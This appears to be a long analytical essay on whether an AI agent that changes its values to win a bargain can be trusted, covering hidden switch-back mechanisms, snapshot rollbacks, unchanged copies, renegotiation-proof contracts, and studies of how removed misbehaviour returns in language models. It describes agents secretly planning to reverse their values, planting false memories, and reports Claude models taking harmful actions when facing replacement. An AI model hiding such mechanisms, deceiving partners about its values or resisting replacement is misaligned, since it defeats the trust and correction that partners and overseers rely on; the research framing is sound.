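An intention gives B the least assurance, because A can drop it as soon as it reconsiders. A disposition may survive reconsideration, but A's original values remain and still give it a reason to get rid of the disposition. Omohundro expects intelligent systems to treat such barriers as problems to solve. He suggests that even a system that felt sick at the thought of changing its own code might build another agent to do the computations it could not do itself, or run new software on top of the old.

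A change in A's values gives B the most assurance. If A judges the future by its present values and foresees what modifying itself would do, it has no reason to seek a reversal after the division and good reason to resist anyone who tries to restore its original values. B can rely on this only as far as A is able to resist. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that an agent makes to itself, so they don't address the possibility that someone else changes it back. A reversal that A arranged before the division needs no further decision from A, so it can take effect whatever A's intentions, dispositions or values are by then.

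## How a value change can be undone

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give the fullest treatment of arranged reversals in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, the published version of the paperclip maximiser paper discussed above. They begin with three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an agent would change its utility function. The conditions are that the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change, that it cares how other agents will treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that quickly became the most powerful in the universe would probably keep its values, because it would have little reason to care how others treated it.

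Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can serve its old values by changing them. Behaving as the new values recommend while keeping the old ones may not be enough. In their example, a villain threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. Pretending wouldn't help, because the villain has a scanner that reads utility functions. A division rule based on A's actual values puts A in a similar position, with a reward in place of the threat.

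### A switch-back mechanism

A switch-back mechanism restores an agent's old values after a value change. The agent sets it up before the change, and it works without the consent of the changed agent, which would refuse.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a paperclip maximiser that adopts its programmers' wishes so that they won't switch it off. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It realises that its past self would have benefited from a mechanism to switch its values back. It remembers being too unintelligent to build one, but its past self might have given it false memories, so it spends a lot of computing power searching itself for the mechanism. It considers destroying itself, but decides that a switch-back is too unlikely to justify it.

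How likely would be likely enough? Suppose that, compared with being destroyed, turning back into a paperclip maximiser would be nine times as bad by the agent's new values as carrying on unchanged would be good. Self-destruction would then make sense if the chance of a switch-back were above 10 per cent. (The numbers here and below are invented, and the calculations are the author's own.)

The changed agent has some advantages over its past self. It may have become more intelligent, and it can keep searching for the reversal mechanism as long as the mechanism lies dormant. An agent that plans a reversal therefore has reason to schedule it soon after the division, before its later self has had much time to search.

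But the past self acts first and might weaken its successor. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a related conflict in an agent whose preferences change as rewards come closer. On Monday, it would rather receive 30 on Wednesday than 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it prefers to take the 16 immediately. If the agent foresees this on Monday, it might limit its future self's intelligence, resources or knowledge to make it follow Monday's plan. An agent about to adopt new values for gain could have the same motive. B therefore can't assume that A can prevent a reversal just because A wants to.

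Miller and colleagues predict that AI systems with many different goals will take precautions against their own past selves. They also expect the burden of these precautions to make a value change less worthwhile, on top of the loss of trust already described.

Precautions against reversal could use up enough resources to make a deal not worth making. In the joint-projects example, a lasting change is worth 0.54 by A's original values, compared with 0.50 without the change. If precautions use up more than about 7 per cent of A's share, the deal leaves A worse off by those values. The changed agent might willingly spend more than that. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of reversal and, by its adopted values, a unit spent on its original aims is worth half as much as a unit spent on the joint projects. It would then give up as much as a tenth of its share to remove the risk, which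 would reduce the deal's worth by its original values to 0.486. Even an agent that never planned a reversal may lose resources this way, because it can't be sure what its past self did.

### Several changes in a row

A changed agent may also give up its adopted values willingly. Miller and colleagues continue the story of the paperclip maximiser and the thumbtack maximiser that formed an alliance by coming to value both products equally. Call the paperclip maximiser's original utility function U1 and the shared one U2. The allies unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt a utility function like its own, U3. They agree, because they expect the three of them to make so many thumbtacks that, by U2, it is worth losing all the paperclips. For example:

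| Response to the threat | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by U1 | Value by U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep U2 and fight | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Adopt U3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The agent has made two voluntary changes, each an improvement by the values it held at the time, and now hates what it originally wanted. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues propose that when the paperclip maximiser adopts U2, it should also give itself a very strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by U1. It would then refuse U3. Its ally could adopt a similar aversion and still accept U3, since by its original values it would gain 60 thumbtacks.

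By itself, this aversion shouldn't worry the thumbtack maximiser much, because it only adds a reason to refuse changes. The agent would still resist a simple return to U1, which would be a loss by U2. But Miller and colleagues suggest that the original paperclip maximiser might also limit its future self's desire to add new restrictions on later changes, which would make it harder for the changed agent to protect its liking for thumbtacks. They acknowledge that other agents will trust the changed agent less if its past self has made its values easier to change, and that a thumbtack maximiser might not trust a partner whose liking for thumbtacks could easily disappear.

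### Five routes back

A's original values can regain control of its resources in several ways, and some of them don't require A to have planned anything:

| Route | Who acts, and when | What they need | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-back mechanism | A sets it up before the change, and it takes effect after the division | Something able to alter A later, which the changed A fails to find or remove | Unexplained programs or arrangements in and around A, and records of what A did before the change |
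| Restored snapshot | A's owner or an ally, at any time after the division | A stored copy of A's earlier state and control of the machines that run A | Backup records, the owner's policies, and a sudden gap in A's memory |
| Unchanged copy | The copy, after the division | Computers to run on and a way to take over A's resources | Records of copying, unexplained use of computing power, and unexpected transfers of control |
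| Partial change | A, whenever it spends its share | Enough of its original values left to decide how it spends | Different parts of A pursuing different aims, or spending that doesn't fit the adopted values |
| Later voluntary change | The changed A, under pressure from another party | The ability to modify itself again and a large enough threat or reward | New negotiations, and other parties who would gain from A's original values |

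Ruling out one route may not help B much. If each of the five routes independently had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41 per cent. Ruling out a switch-back mechanism would reduce this only to 34 per cent. In the joint-projects example, that would raise what B can expect from about 0.72 to 0.75. If A is planning a reversal, B may gain even less, because A can choose a route that B hasn't checked.

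### Snapshots in ordinary use

A snapshot is a stored copy of an agent's full state that can be used to restore the agent to that state. A rollback replaces a system's current state with an earlier one. AI developers already store earlier versions of their models and return to them, for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such rollback. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model too eager to please, so that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. On 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had changed the model's behaviour through training but did not have to train it again to undo the change.

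OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another case from June 2025. OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had flagged more of the model's content. The company calls this version a "snapshot", a term it also uses in *Deprecations*, a page that tells developers when it will shut down older models. A snapshot in this sense is a version of a model, which is less than the full state of an agent with its own memories and possessions.

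Outside pressure can also bring an old model back. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o easily available again the week after GPT-5 replaced it (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, attributes the model's return to a public outcry. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, but developers could still use it in their own software at the time.

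In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every publicly released model and every model in significant internal use. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make past models available again. Anthropic describes this as a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

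According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its website, and to developers on request.

These cases show that an owner can quickly restore an earlier version of a model and may have good reasons to keep one, although none of the models changed its own values to win a larger share of anything. If A belongs to a company, B therefore needs assurance from the company as well as from A. Even if A sincerely intends to keep its adopted values, the company might restore an older version because customers preferred it or the new one had a fault.

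If A were restored from a full snapshot taken before the change, it would not remember the division, so whoever restored it would have to tell it what it now owned. If A's memories are separate from its weights, the owner could restore only the weights, and A would regain its original values but still know about the division.

Destroying old versions would reassure B, but it might cause other problems. Anthropic reports that in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company hopes that preserving models will reduce this risk. In a post, Häggström, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on value changes, opposes a promise to preserve every model. He argues that if a released model turned out to be extremely dangerous, its developer might need to destroy the weights to prevent anyone from stealing them or an AI system from smuggling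 them out. He also thinks that if society has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, its developers shouldn't have built that system. A commenter on the post suggests keeping a dangerous model offline for study and deleting it permanently after a set period. B might accept a similar arrangement if the deletion came before the division.

### A copy that never changed

A's original values might also survive in another agent, such as a copy that A makes before modifying itself. The copy could take over A's share after the division. The changed A would have reason to resist, so the copy would need a way to gain control, such as access it had before the change or help from whoever runs A's machines.

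B might find nothing wrong with A itself, because all the evidence would be elsewhere. A copy might also exist for innocent reasons. Suppose A sends one towards a distant galaxy at 99 per cent of the speed of light and changes its own values a year later. If A immediately sends a message asking the copy to make the same change, the message will take 99 years to catch up. The copy would then judge the request by its original values and might refuse.

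B also can't assume that a copy still has the values A had when A made it. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an agent that sends a clone to explore another solar system. If the agent and clone have preferences that depend on how much time has passed, they may disagree when the clone returns, because less time has passed for the fast-moving clone.

### A change that was only partial

A may not have replaced its original values completely. It might have changed its main program but left other parts unchanged, or it might have given its new aims less weight than it believes. B might then see the original values take over again without any further change to A.

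A small error in the weights can matter a great deal. Suppose A is meant to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, but gives paperclips 51 per cent of the weight and thumbtacks 49 per cent. If both take the same resources to make and each extra item is worth as much as the last, A will make only paperclips. If each extra item is worth less than the one before, the error may do little harm. For example, if A's utility from each product is the logarithm of the amount it makes, A will spend 51 per cent of its resources on paperclips and 49 per cent on thumbtacks. B therefore needs to know both the weights and how A's utility grows with the amount of each product.

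In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI made another kind of partial change before the rollback by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm, although the underlying model, which had learned to flatter, was unchanged. If A's adopted values existed only in such instructions, anyone able to edit the instructions could remove them.

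A's behaviour may give B some evidence. Miller and colleagues argue that agents' actions usually reveal some of their values, and that to hide them, agents must act against their own interests. An agent spread over light-years would find it particularly hard to hide its values, because its code would be in many places and it would have trouble coordinating its actions. But B may not see A spend much until after the division, too late for the evidence to affect A's share.

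### A new bargain

Even if A has changed completely and no old copy exists, another party, C, that would benefit from A's original values might later persuade A to restore them. By A's adopted values, a unit spent on its original aims is again worth half as much as one spent on its adopted aims. To persuade A with a reward, C would have to more than double A's resources. A threat could require much less from C. If C can credibly threaten to destroy more than half of A's share, A does better by its adopted values to give in and keep everything.

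A could make itself averse to giving in to threats, as Miller and colleagues suggest for blackmail. They point out that blackmail is hard to define precisely enough for the agent to refuse blackmailers but still pay $3.95 to a barista who won't hand over a latte for less.

B can't expose a plan for this kind of reversal if nobody has made one by the time of the division. It can only look for parties that would gain from A's original values and ask whether they could put enough pressure on A. If A arranged before the change for C to make the threat, B would at least have an agreement to look for. That arrangement would closely resemble a switch-back mechanism, except that A would have to consent to the final step.

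A might resist C to protect its reputation, since future partners may avoid an agent that has broken a deal. Miller and colleagues think reputation matters less to an agent that can change its values. After breaking a promise to one partner, it could modify itself again so that the next partner would trust it.

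## Renegotiation after the division

If A changed its values to win its share and another party later persuades it to change them back, the two are in effect renegotiating. Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A person or firm can gain by binding itself before it bargains, but afterwards everyone who could release it may want to do so. An arrangement is renegotiation-proof if the parties able to alter it will never all want to.

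### Contracts with third parties

Schelling's house buyer bound himself by betting a third party $5,000 that he would pay no more than $16,000. A player can also hire a delegate under a contract that makes the delegate stand firm where the player would have given way, which economists call strategic delegation. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) lists many uses of such contracts. For example, a firm can gain an advantage over competitors through how its owners pay its managers or through its debts to a lender.

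The standard objection is that the contract won't last once the player needs it. Suppose the seller ignores the bet and insists on $17,000. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so without the bet he would gain $3,000 by buying it. The third party gets nothing if the buyer walks away. If the buyer instead pays the third party $1,000 to cancel the bet and then buys the house, the third party gains $1,000, the buyer gains $2,000, and the seller gets his price. A seller who foresees this has no reason to lower his price.

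Gerratana and Koçkesen explain why the objection is so general. A contract with a third party changes the outcome only by making the player act against its own interests in some situation that should never arise. If that situation does arise, the player and the third party can gain by rewriting the contract. If nothing prevents them, they will do so, and the opponent can therefore ignore the contract from the start.

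### An ultimatum game with a delegate

Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this with a small ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a low or a high offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. An earlier version of their work, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, gives these payoffs:

| | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer | 2 for the proposer, 1 for the responder | 0 for both |
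| High offer | 1 for the proposer, 2 for the responder | 0 for both |

A responder that responds for itself accepts either offer, since even the low offer gives it 1 and rejecting gives it 0. The proposer knows this and makes the low offer. The responder would get 2 if it could convince the proposer that it would reject the low offer, so it considers hiring a delegate to respond in its place.

If the proposer can see the delegate's contract and nobody can change it, delegation works perfectly. The responder pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, so the proposer makes the high offer.

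If nobody can change the contract but the proposer can't see it, either offer is possible. The economist Michael Katz showed in 1991 that secret contracts don't change which outcomes of a game are Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player could gain by changing only its own plan. But some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not carry out without a contract, such as the responder's threat to reject a low offer, and a secret contract can make the player willing to carry out such a threat.

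*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies a version in which the proposer gets $5 and the responder $1 from a low offer, and the reverse from a high one. The responder can give its delegate a tough contract, which rewards it for rejecting the low offer, or a weak one, which rewards it for accepting any offer. The proposer knows it is facing a delegate but not which contract the delegate has. It should make the high offer if it thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the contract is tough.

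The responder might hire nobody because it expects the proposer to assume that any delegate has a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok think this assumption is unreasonable. A responder that planned to accept the low offer could do so without paying for a delegate, so a proposer that meets a delegate should suspect a tough contract.

If the responder and its delegate can change the contract after both have seen the offer, hiring a delegate is useless. After a low offer, they would agree that the delegate should accept it, and they would share the 1 unit they gained. The proposer expects this and makes the low offer.

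### A third party that cannot see the offer

The result changes if the responder can see whether its delegate accepted but never learns which offer the proposer made. In the 2008 version of the game, the delegate receives the responder's payoff from the game and in return pays the responder 2 if it accepts an offer and 0.5 if it rejects one. The delegate would get nothing if it did not take the job. Its choices are then worth:

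| | Delegate accepts | Delegate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| High offer | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The delegate rejects a low offer and accepts a high one, so the proposer makes the high offer and the responder gets 2.

Suppose the proposer makes a low offer anyway. The delegate and the responder could both gain from a new contract under which the delegate accepts the offer and pays the responder 0.75. The delegate would gain 0.25 instead of losing 0.5, and the responder would get 0.75 instead of 0.5. But the responder doesn't know that the offer was low. If the offer was high, the existing contract gives the responder 2, so the responder would lose 1.25 by agreeing to the change. The delegate's proposal is no evidence of a low offer, because a delegate with a high offer would gain even more from the new contract. The responder therefore has good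 reason to refuse.

The delegate can't solve this by offering more. To satisfy a responder who suspects a high offer, it would have to pay more than 2 for accepting. After a low offer, it would then lose more than 1, which is worse than rejecting the offer and losing 0.5.

Gerratana and Koçkesen stress that the responder must remain unable to verify the offer even after the game. If it could verify the offer later, the contract could depend on it, and the threat would again lose its credibility. The responder therefore benefits from being unable to verify the offer. Even then, commitment is not guaranteed, because the low offer is still an equilibrium.

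### Where the same ignorance doesn't help

The second game is a battle of the sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. The leader chooses a place first, and the follower sees the choice before making its own. In the 2008 version, each player gets 2 for meeting at its own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet.

Without a contract, the follower goes wherever the leader has gone, so the leader picks its own favourite. The follower would like to commit to going to its own favourite whatever the leader does. It could hire a delegate that must pay the follower 2 if the delegate goes there and at least 3 if it goes anywhere else.

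Suppose the leader goes to its own favourite place anyway. Under the contract, the delegate goes to the other place, gets 0 from the game and pays the follower 2. The delegate can instead propose to pay 2.5 wherever it goes. The follower can't see where the leader went, but the old contract gives the follower 2 in either case, so 2.5 is always an improvement. The delegate then joins the leader, gets 1, pays 2.5 and loses 1.5 instead of 2. The leader can foresee this, so the contract doesn't influence its choice.

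A commitment can therefore survive if the third party fears it would lose by releasing the player. This condition holds for the responder in the ultimatum game, because the third party would lose by agreeing to a new contract after a high offer, but not for the follower in the battle of the sexes.

| Type of contract | Offer in the ultimatum game | Meeting place in the battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
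| Observable and fixed | High | Follower's favourite |
| Unobservable and fixed | High or low | Either |
| Renegotiable, with the first move visible to both parties to the contract | Low | Leader's favourite |
| Renegotiable, with the first move hidden from one of them | High or low | Leader's favourite |

Gerratana and Koçkesen also apply their theory to two firms that choose how much to produce, one after the other. The leader normally gains by producing a lot, because the follower then cuts back. The follower can discourage this by signing a contract that gives it a reason not to cut back. Under the paper's assumptions, even a renegotiable contract can reduce the leader's output to what it would be if both firms chose at the same time, but no lower.

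### Private information and costly payments

The player itself may know something that the third party doesn't. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers know the same things, the contract is useless, because they would rewrite it as soon as the competitor entered. If one side has private information, they may be unable to agree on lower production, so the prospect of high production can keep the competitor out.

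Gerratana and Koçkesen use a simple entry game of this kind in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*. The competitor gains 2 if it enters and the firm tolerates it, loses 1 if it enters and the firm fights, and gets 0 if it stays out. Only the firm knows whether fighting would cost it a little or a lot. Suppose tolerating the competitor is better than fighting by 1 for a low-cost firm and by 3 for a high-cost firm. If a contract makes the firm pay a third party 2 when it doesn't fight, a low-cost firm will fight, and a high-cost firm will tolerate the competitor and pay.

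After the competitor enters, a low-cost firm would be willing to pay 0.5 to be free of the contract. But the third party has reason to refuse, because it can't tell a low-cost firm from a high-cost one, which would otherwise pay it 2. The competitor stays out if it thinks the chance that the firm is low-cost is above two thirds. Raising the penalty above 3 would make both kinds of firm fight, but this threat would be renegotiated away, because the third party would never expect to collect the penalty and so would cancel it for any small payment.

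Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied competitors that publicly announce contracts with their delegates but may secretly rewrite them before the delegates receive private information. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary, an announcement can still influence the other side, depending on how each side responds when the other increases its activity and whether each side's actions help or harm the other.

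A contract may also last because the player can't compensate the third party. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) showed that when the two can't transfer their gains to each other, a renegotiable contract can bind in some games even if the third party sees the opponent's move. Schelling's buyer would have been in this position if he had had no way to pay for his release.

A contract can withstand renegotiation when side payments are possible but wasteful. In Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, side payments cause a loss that grows with their size. The original contract can then change the delegate's pay sharply at the intended outcome, so that moving away from it requires a side payment too costly to be worthwhile. Polo and Tedeschi prove that even a very small loss is enough, provided that it grows with the payment. In their model, renegotiable contracts can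 then achieve every outcome that fixed contracts can.

### A coin toss that punishes new offers

The simplest remedy would be a clause that forbids renegotiation, but courts generally refuse to enforce one. In a 1919 case, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) proposes a contract that the parties can still change but that makes offering a change expensive.

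They start from a problem that Fudenberg and Tirole studied in 1990. An employer can't see how hard a worker tries, so it ties her pay to the results. The worker dislikes risk, and once she has done the work, the risk no longer serves a purpose. The employer can then save money by offering her a slightly lower but certain wage. But if she expects this offer, she has no reason to work hard. Fudenberg and Tirole found that, because of the threat of renegotiation, the employer can't ensure that she always works hard.

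Under the new contract, the worker can secretly report that the employer has made a new offer. The contract then tosses a coin, secretly tells her the result, and makes her original terms either better or worse. For example, suppose the original terms are worth 10 to her and the coin changes this to 17 or 2. Without a new offer, she has no reason to make a report, because the average is only 9.5. But if the employer offers new terms worth 10.5, she reports the offer, keeps the original contract if the coin gives her 17, and accepts the new terms if it gives her 2. She can then expect 13.75. The employer wanted to save a little by removing her risk and instead has to pay much more, so it makes no new offer. (These numbers are invented.)

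The employer must not learn about the report or the coin toss before making an offer, or it could adjust the offer to avoid the punishment. The messages become public only if the parties carry out the original contract. Attar and colleagues show that a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared public ledger, can enforce these conditions with existing cryptography and without a trusted mediator.

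In the 2025 version, the contract requires the worker to report before she answers the new offer. In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) show that nobody needs to monitor the timing, because it is in her own interest to report before answering. They also extend the method to unlimited rounds of renegotiation and to offers that add to the original contract instead of replacing it. These results considerably weaken the standard objection, at least where the contract can make the party that proposes a change pay for it.

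### When nobody with the original values is left

None of these papers considers agents that change their own values, so the application to A is the author's inference, and its numbers are invented.

When A adopts new values for gain, its original self is like a player that hires a delegate, because it hands its future share to an agent that will use it differently. The standard objection is that the player and the delegate will later agree on something better for both. A's original self, however, becomes the delegate. If nobody with the original values survives, the changed A has no one to renegotiate with, and by its adopted values it has no reason to change back. The same is true of an agent that replaces its values for any bargaining purpose, but not of one that only adds a surrogate goal (a goal meant to draw threats away from what it originally valued) and keeps its existing values.

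A might try to get around this by leaving a reward with a neutral party, D, before changing its values. Suppose the changed A's share is worth 40 by its adopted values and would be worth nothing by those values if A changed back. D holds resources worth 50 by the adopted values, and must spend them on the adopted aims if A changes back and destroy them if it doesn't. The changed A would then gain 10 by changing back.

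But D and the changed A can do better by ignoring their instructions. D could give A resources worth 30, keep the rest, and let A keep its adopted values. A's original self no longer exists to object. The standard objection now helps B, because it undermines A's plan to reverse the change. To prevent this, A would need a program that neither D nor the changed A could alter.

### Buying back the original values

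If an unchanged copy of A, or an ally with A's original values, still exists, the changed A can renegotiate with that party, C. If C has resources of its own, it can offer to use some of them for A's adopted aims in return for A changing back. Giving the resources to A would not help, because A would change back and spend them as C would have.

In the joint-projects example, a reversal would raise the value of A's share, measured by the original values, from 0.54 to 0.6, a gain of 0.06 for C. If A's adopted values again give the original aims half the weight of the joint projects, the changed A would lose 0.3 by reversing. For each unit that C switches to the joint projects, the changed A gains 0.5 and C loses 0.1. The changed A would agree to reverse only if C switched more than 0.6 units, and C would agree only to switch less than 0.6, so no deal is possible.

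The general condition has two parts. Let G be what the original values gain from the reversal and L what the adopted values lose. Let b be what C's payment is worth to the adopted values and c what it costs the original ones. Both sides accept if

b > L and c < G.

If all resources are equally good for every purpose, the ratio of b to L is the same as the ratio of c to G, so the two conditions can't both hold. A deal becomes possible when A and C hold resources that suit different purposes, as galaxies might:

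| | Worth to C if used for the original aims | Worth to the changed A if used for the joint projects |
|---|---|---|
| A's share | 60 | 40 |
| C's resources | 30 | 50 |

Suppose C cares only about the original aims and the changed A only about the joint projects. C offers to use all its resources for the joint projects if A changes back. C's total rises from 30 to 60, and the total by A's adopted values rises from 40 to 50. Here G is 60, c is 30, L is 40 and b is 50, so both accept.

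A and C could make this deal without a reversal by exchanging their resources. The changed A would keep its adopted values and use C's former resources for the joint projects. A rule that prevented A from changing back would not prevent this exchange, and it wouldn't need to, since B wants the joint projects and now gets more of them.

B can lose from other deals. Suppose C's resources are worth only 30 when used for the joint projects, and A's adopted values give half weight to the original aims. Judged by those adopted values, the outcome without a deal is worth 55, with 40 from the joint projects and 15 from C's spending on the original aims. If A changes back and C takes over the joint projects, the outcome is worth 60, with 30 from the joint projects and 30 from the original aims. The changed A therefore agrees to the reversal, and B loses a quarter of the joint projects.

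A would refuse this deal if its adopted values gave no weight to its original aims, because the joint projects would shrink from 40 to 30. B should therefore ask both whether A's adopted values will last and how much weight they still give to its original aims. A can give up that weight without changing its spending, since it would spend its whole share on the joint projects either way.

A deal that benefits both A and C can still fail because neither can trust the other. If A changes back first, it has the same values as C, and both would rather spend C's resources on the original aims than on the joint projects, as agreed. If C spends its resources on the joint projects first, the changed A no longer has any reason to change back. They would need some way to make the spending and the reversal happen together, perhaps through a smart contract that could verify A's values.

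C also has to know that A has changed back. If B's methods for inspecting A are available to everyone, C can use them too, which makes a buyback easier. B would prefer that C couldn't inspect A, much as the responder in the ultimatum game benefited from lacking information.

A charge on C's payment could also block a harmful deal. In the example where B loses a quarter of the joint projects, the changed A gains only 5 from the deal, so it would refuse if the charge took more than a sixth of C's payment of 30. The coin toss that Attar and colleagues propose would be harder to use. It deters the employer because the employer signed the original contract and has to pay if the coin favours the worker. C has signed nothing, so B would have to identify C before the division and get it to place enough of its own resources under the contract.

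## Testing whether changed values will last

C can buy back A's original values only if A agrees to the deal, but A's adopted values might also wear off without anyone's agreement. An agent that spends its share over millions of years will probably keep learning, which may disturb what it learned before. B therefore has reason to examine A itself to see how firmly it holds its new values.

B can't wait millions of years to see whether A's new values last, but it could train a copy of A on new material and check whether the old behaviour returns. Researchers already run this kind of test on language models. They train a behaviour into or out of a model, continue training it on unrelated data, and measure how much of the old behaviour comes back. None of the experiments below involves an agent that changed its values to gain resources, so applying them to A is the author's inference.

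### Training a behaviour out

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contains a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher chose it, the model gives that answer. Without a hint, it works normally. The second was trained only on computer code with security flaws, but it gives harmful answers to many kinds of unrelated questions. When a user complained of boredom, for example, it suggested expired medicines.

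To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 questions with and without a hint. They counted how often a model that was right without the hint switched to the wrong answer when given the hint. GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of their two main models, switched 26 per cent of the time before they taught it to cheat and 70 per cent afterwards.

They then tried several ways of removing the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from 1,000 example questions with hints, each followed by honest reasoning and the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and is rewarded for right ones and penalised for those the hints suggest. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from examples of cheating. It worked badly on GPT-OSS-20B, which still cheated 45 per cent of the time.

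The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a variant of reinforcement learning. A partly corrected model rarely begins to cheat, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice at stopping once it has begun. PEARL provides this practice by cutting off the cheating model's answers at random points and having the model being trained continue from there. That model receives a reward if it recovers and ends with the right answer.

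He, Jiang and colleagues tested durability in two ways. They trained the corrected models on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with cheating, and they separately trained them on up to 2,000 new examples of cheating. GPT-OSS-20B then cheated at these rates:

| Method of removal | Straight after removal | After unrelated training | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
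| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning had reduced cheating by about 64 percentage points. Unrelated training brought back 8 per cent of that reduction, and training on cheating brought back 46 per cent. For PEARL, the figures are 3 and 29 per cent. (These percentages are the author's own calculation.)

The larger figures may exaggerate how much of the old behaviour survived. The researchers had originally used 2,000 examples to teach the model to cheat, so another 2,000 might teach it again even if no effect of the first training remained. B would face the same difficulty if it trained a copy of A on examples of A's original behaviour. The results of the unrelated training are better evidence that something survived, because that training contained no examples of cheating.

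A behaviour that is rare immediately after its removal may still return easily. On Qwen3-4B, the smaller model, PEARL reduced cheating to 1.6 per cent and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 3.9 per cent. After 500 examples of cheating, the rate was about 7.5 per cent for both versions, and after 2,000 the version with supervised fine-tuning cheated less.

The second model organism is probably a better guide to value change, because values affect behaviour in many situations, not only when a prompt contains a particular hint. At first, 29.5 per cent of its answers to a set of test questions were harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced this to 3.8 per cent, reinforcement learning to 3.2 per cent and PEARL to 1.0 per cent. The researchers then trained these models on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. Harmful answers rose to 14.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning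 and 6.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, but stayed under 2 per cent after PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the harmful behaviour back.

That is encouraging for B, since it suggests a thorough change can survive a lot of training in the opposite direction. But PEARL needs a collection of the model's old answers, so an agent that used it on itself would have to record its original behaviour in detail. Anyone who kept the record could use it to train the original behaviour back in.

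The results also depend on which model judges the answers. PEARL's rate was 3.8 per cent when judged by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but 8.3 and 12.1 per cent when judged by two other models. PEARL still had the lowest rate under every judge. If A and B use such a test, they should agree on the judge and the passing score before they see any results.

### What earlier training leaves behind

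In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation of why old behaviour returns. They proposed that language models are elastic. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, and its developers then align it by training it on a much smaller set of examples meant to make it safe and helpful. Ji and colleagues found that models tend to keep their original patterns during alignment, and that the more deeply a model had been aligned, the faster it went back when they trained it in the opposite direction. In their account, the influence of each set of training data grows with its size, so the original text has more influence than the alignment examples.

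If A resembles these models, and its original values come from far more training than its adopted ones, almost any further learning might move it back towards the original values. Later work supports part of this explanation but adds other causes.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how a single small step of training changes the chance that a model's answer has some property, such as being safe. At a given word in an answer, let a be the chance that the finished answer will have the property. Let n measure how narrow the model's choice of next word is in answers that have the property, and let m measure the same thing in answers that lack it. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same word and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. In a simplified case of the theory,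 the change is proportional to

a(1 − a)[D − an + (1 − a)m].

D is the driving force, which is positive if the training data look more like the model's answers with the property than like those without it. The other two terms inside the brackets make up the rebound force, which depends on the model's present state and not on the new data. The rebound force usually lowers a when it is high and raises it when it is low. A newly misbehaving model should therefore be unstable too, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour.

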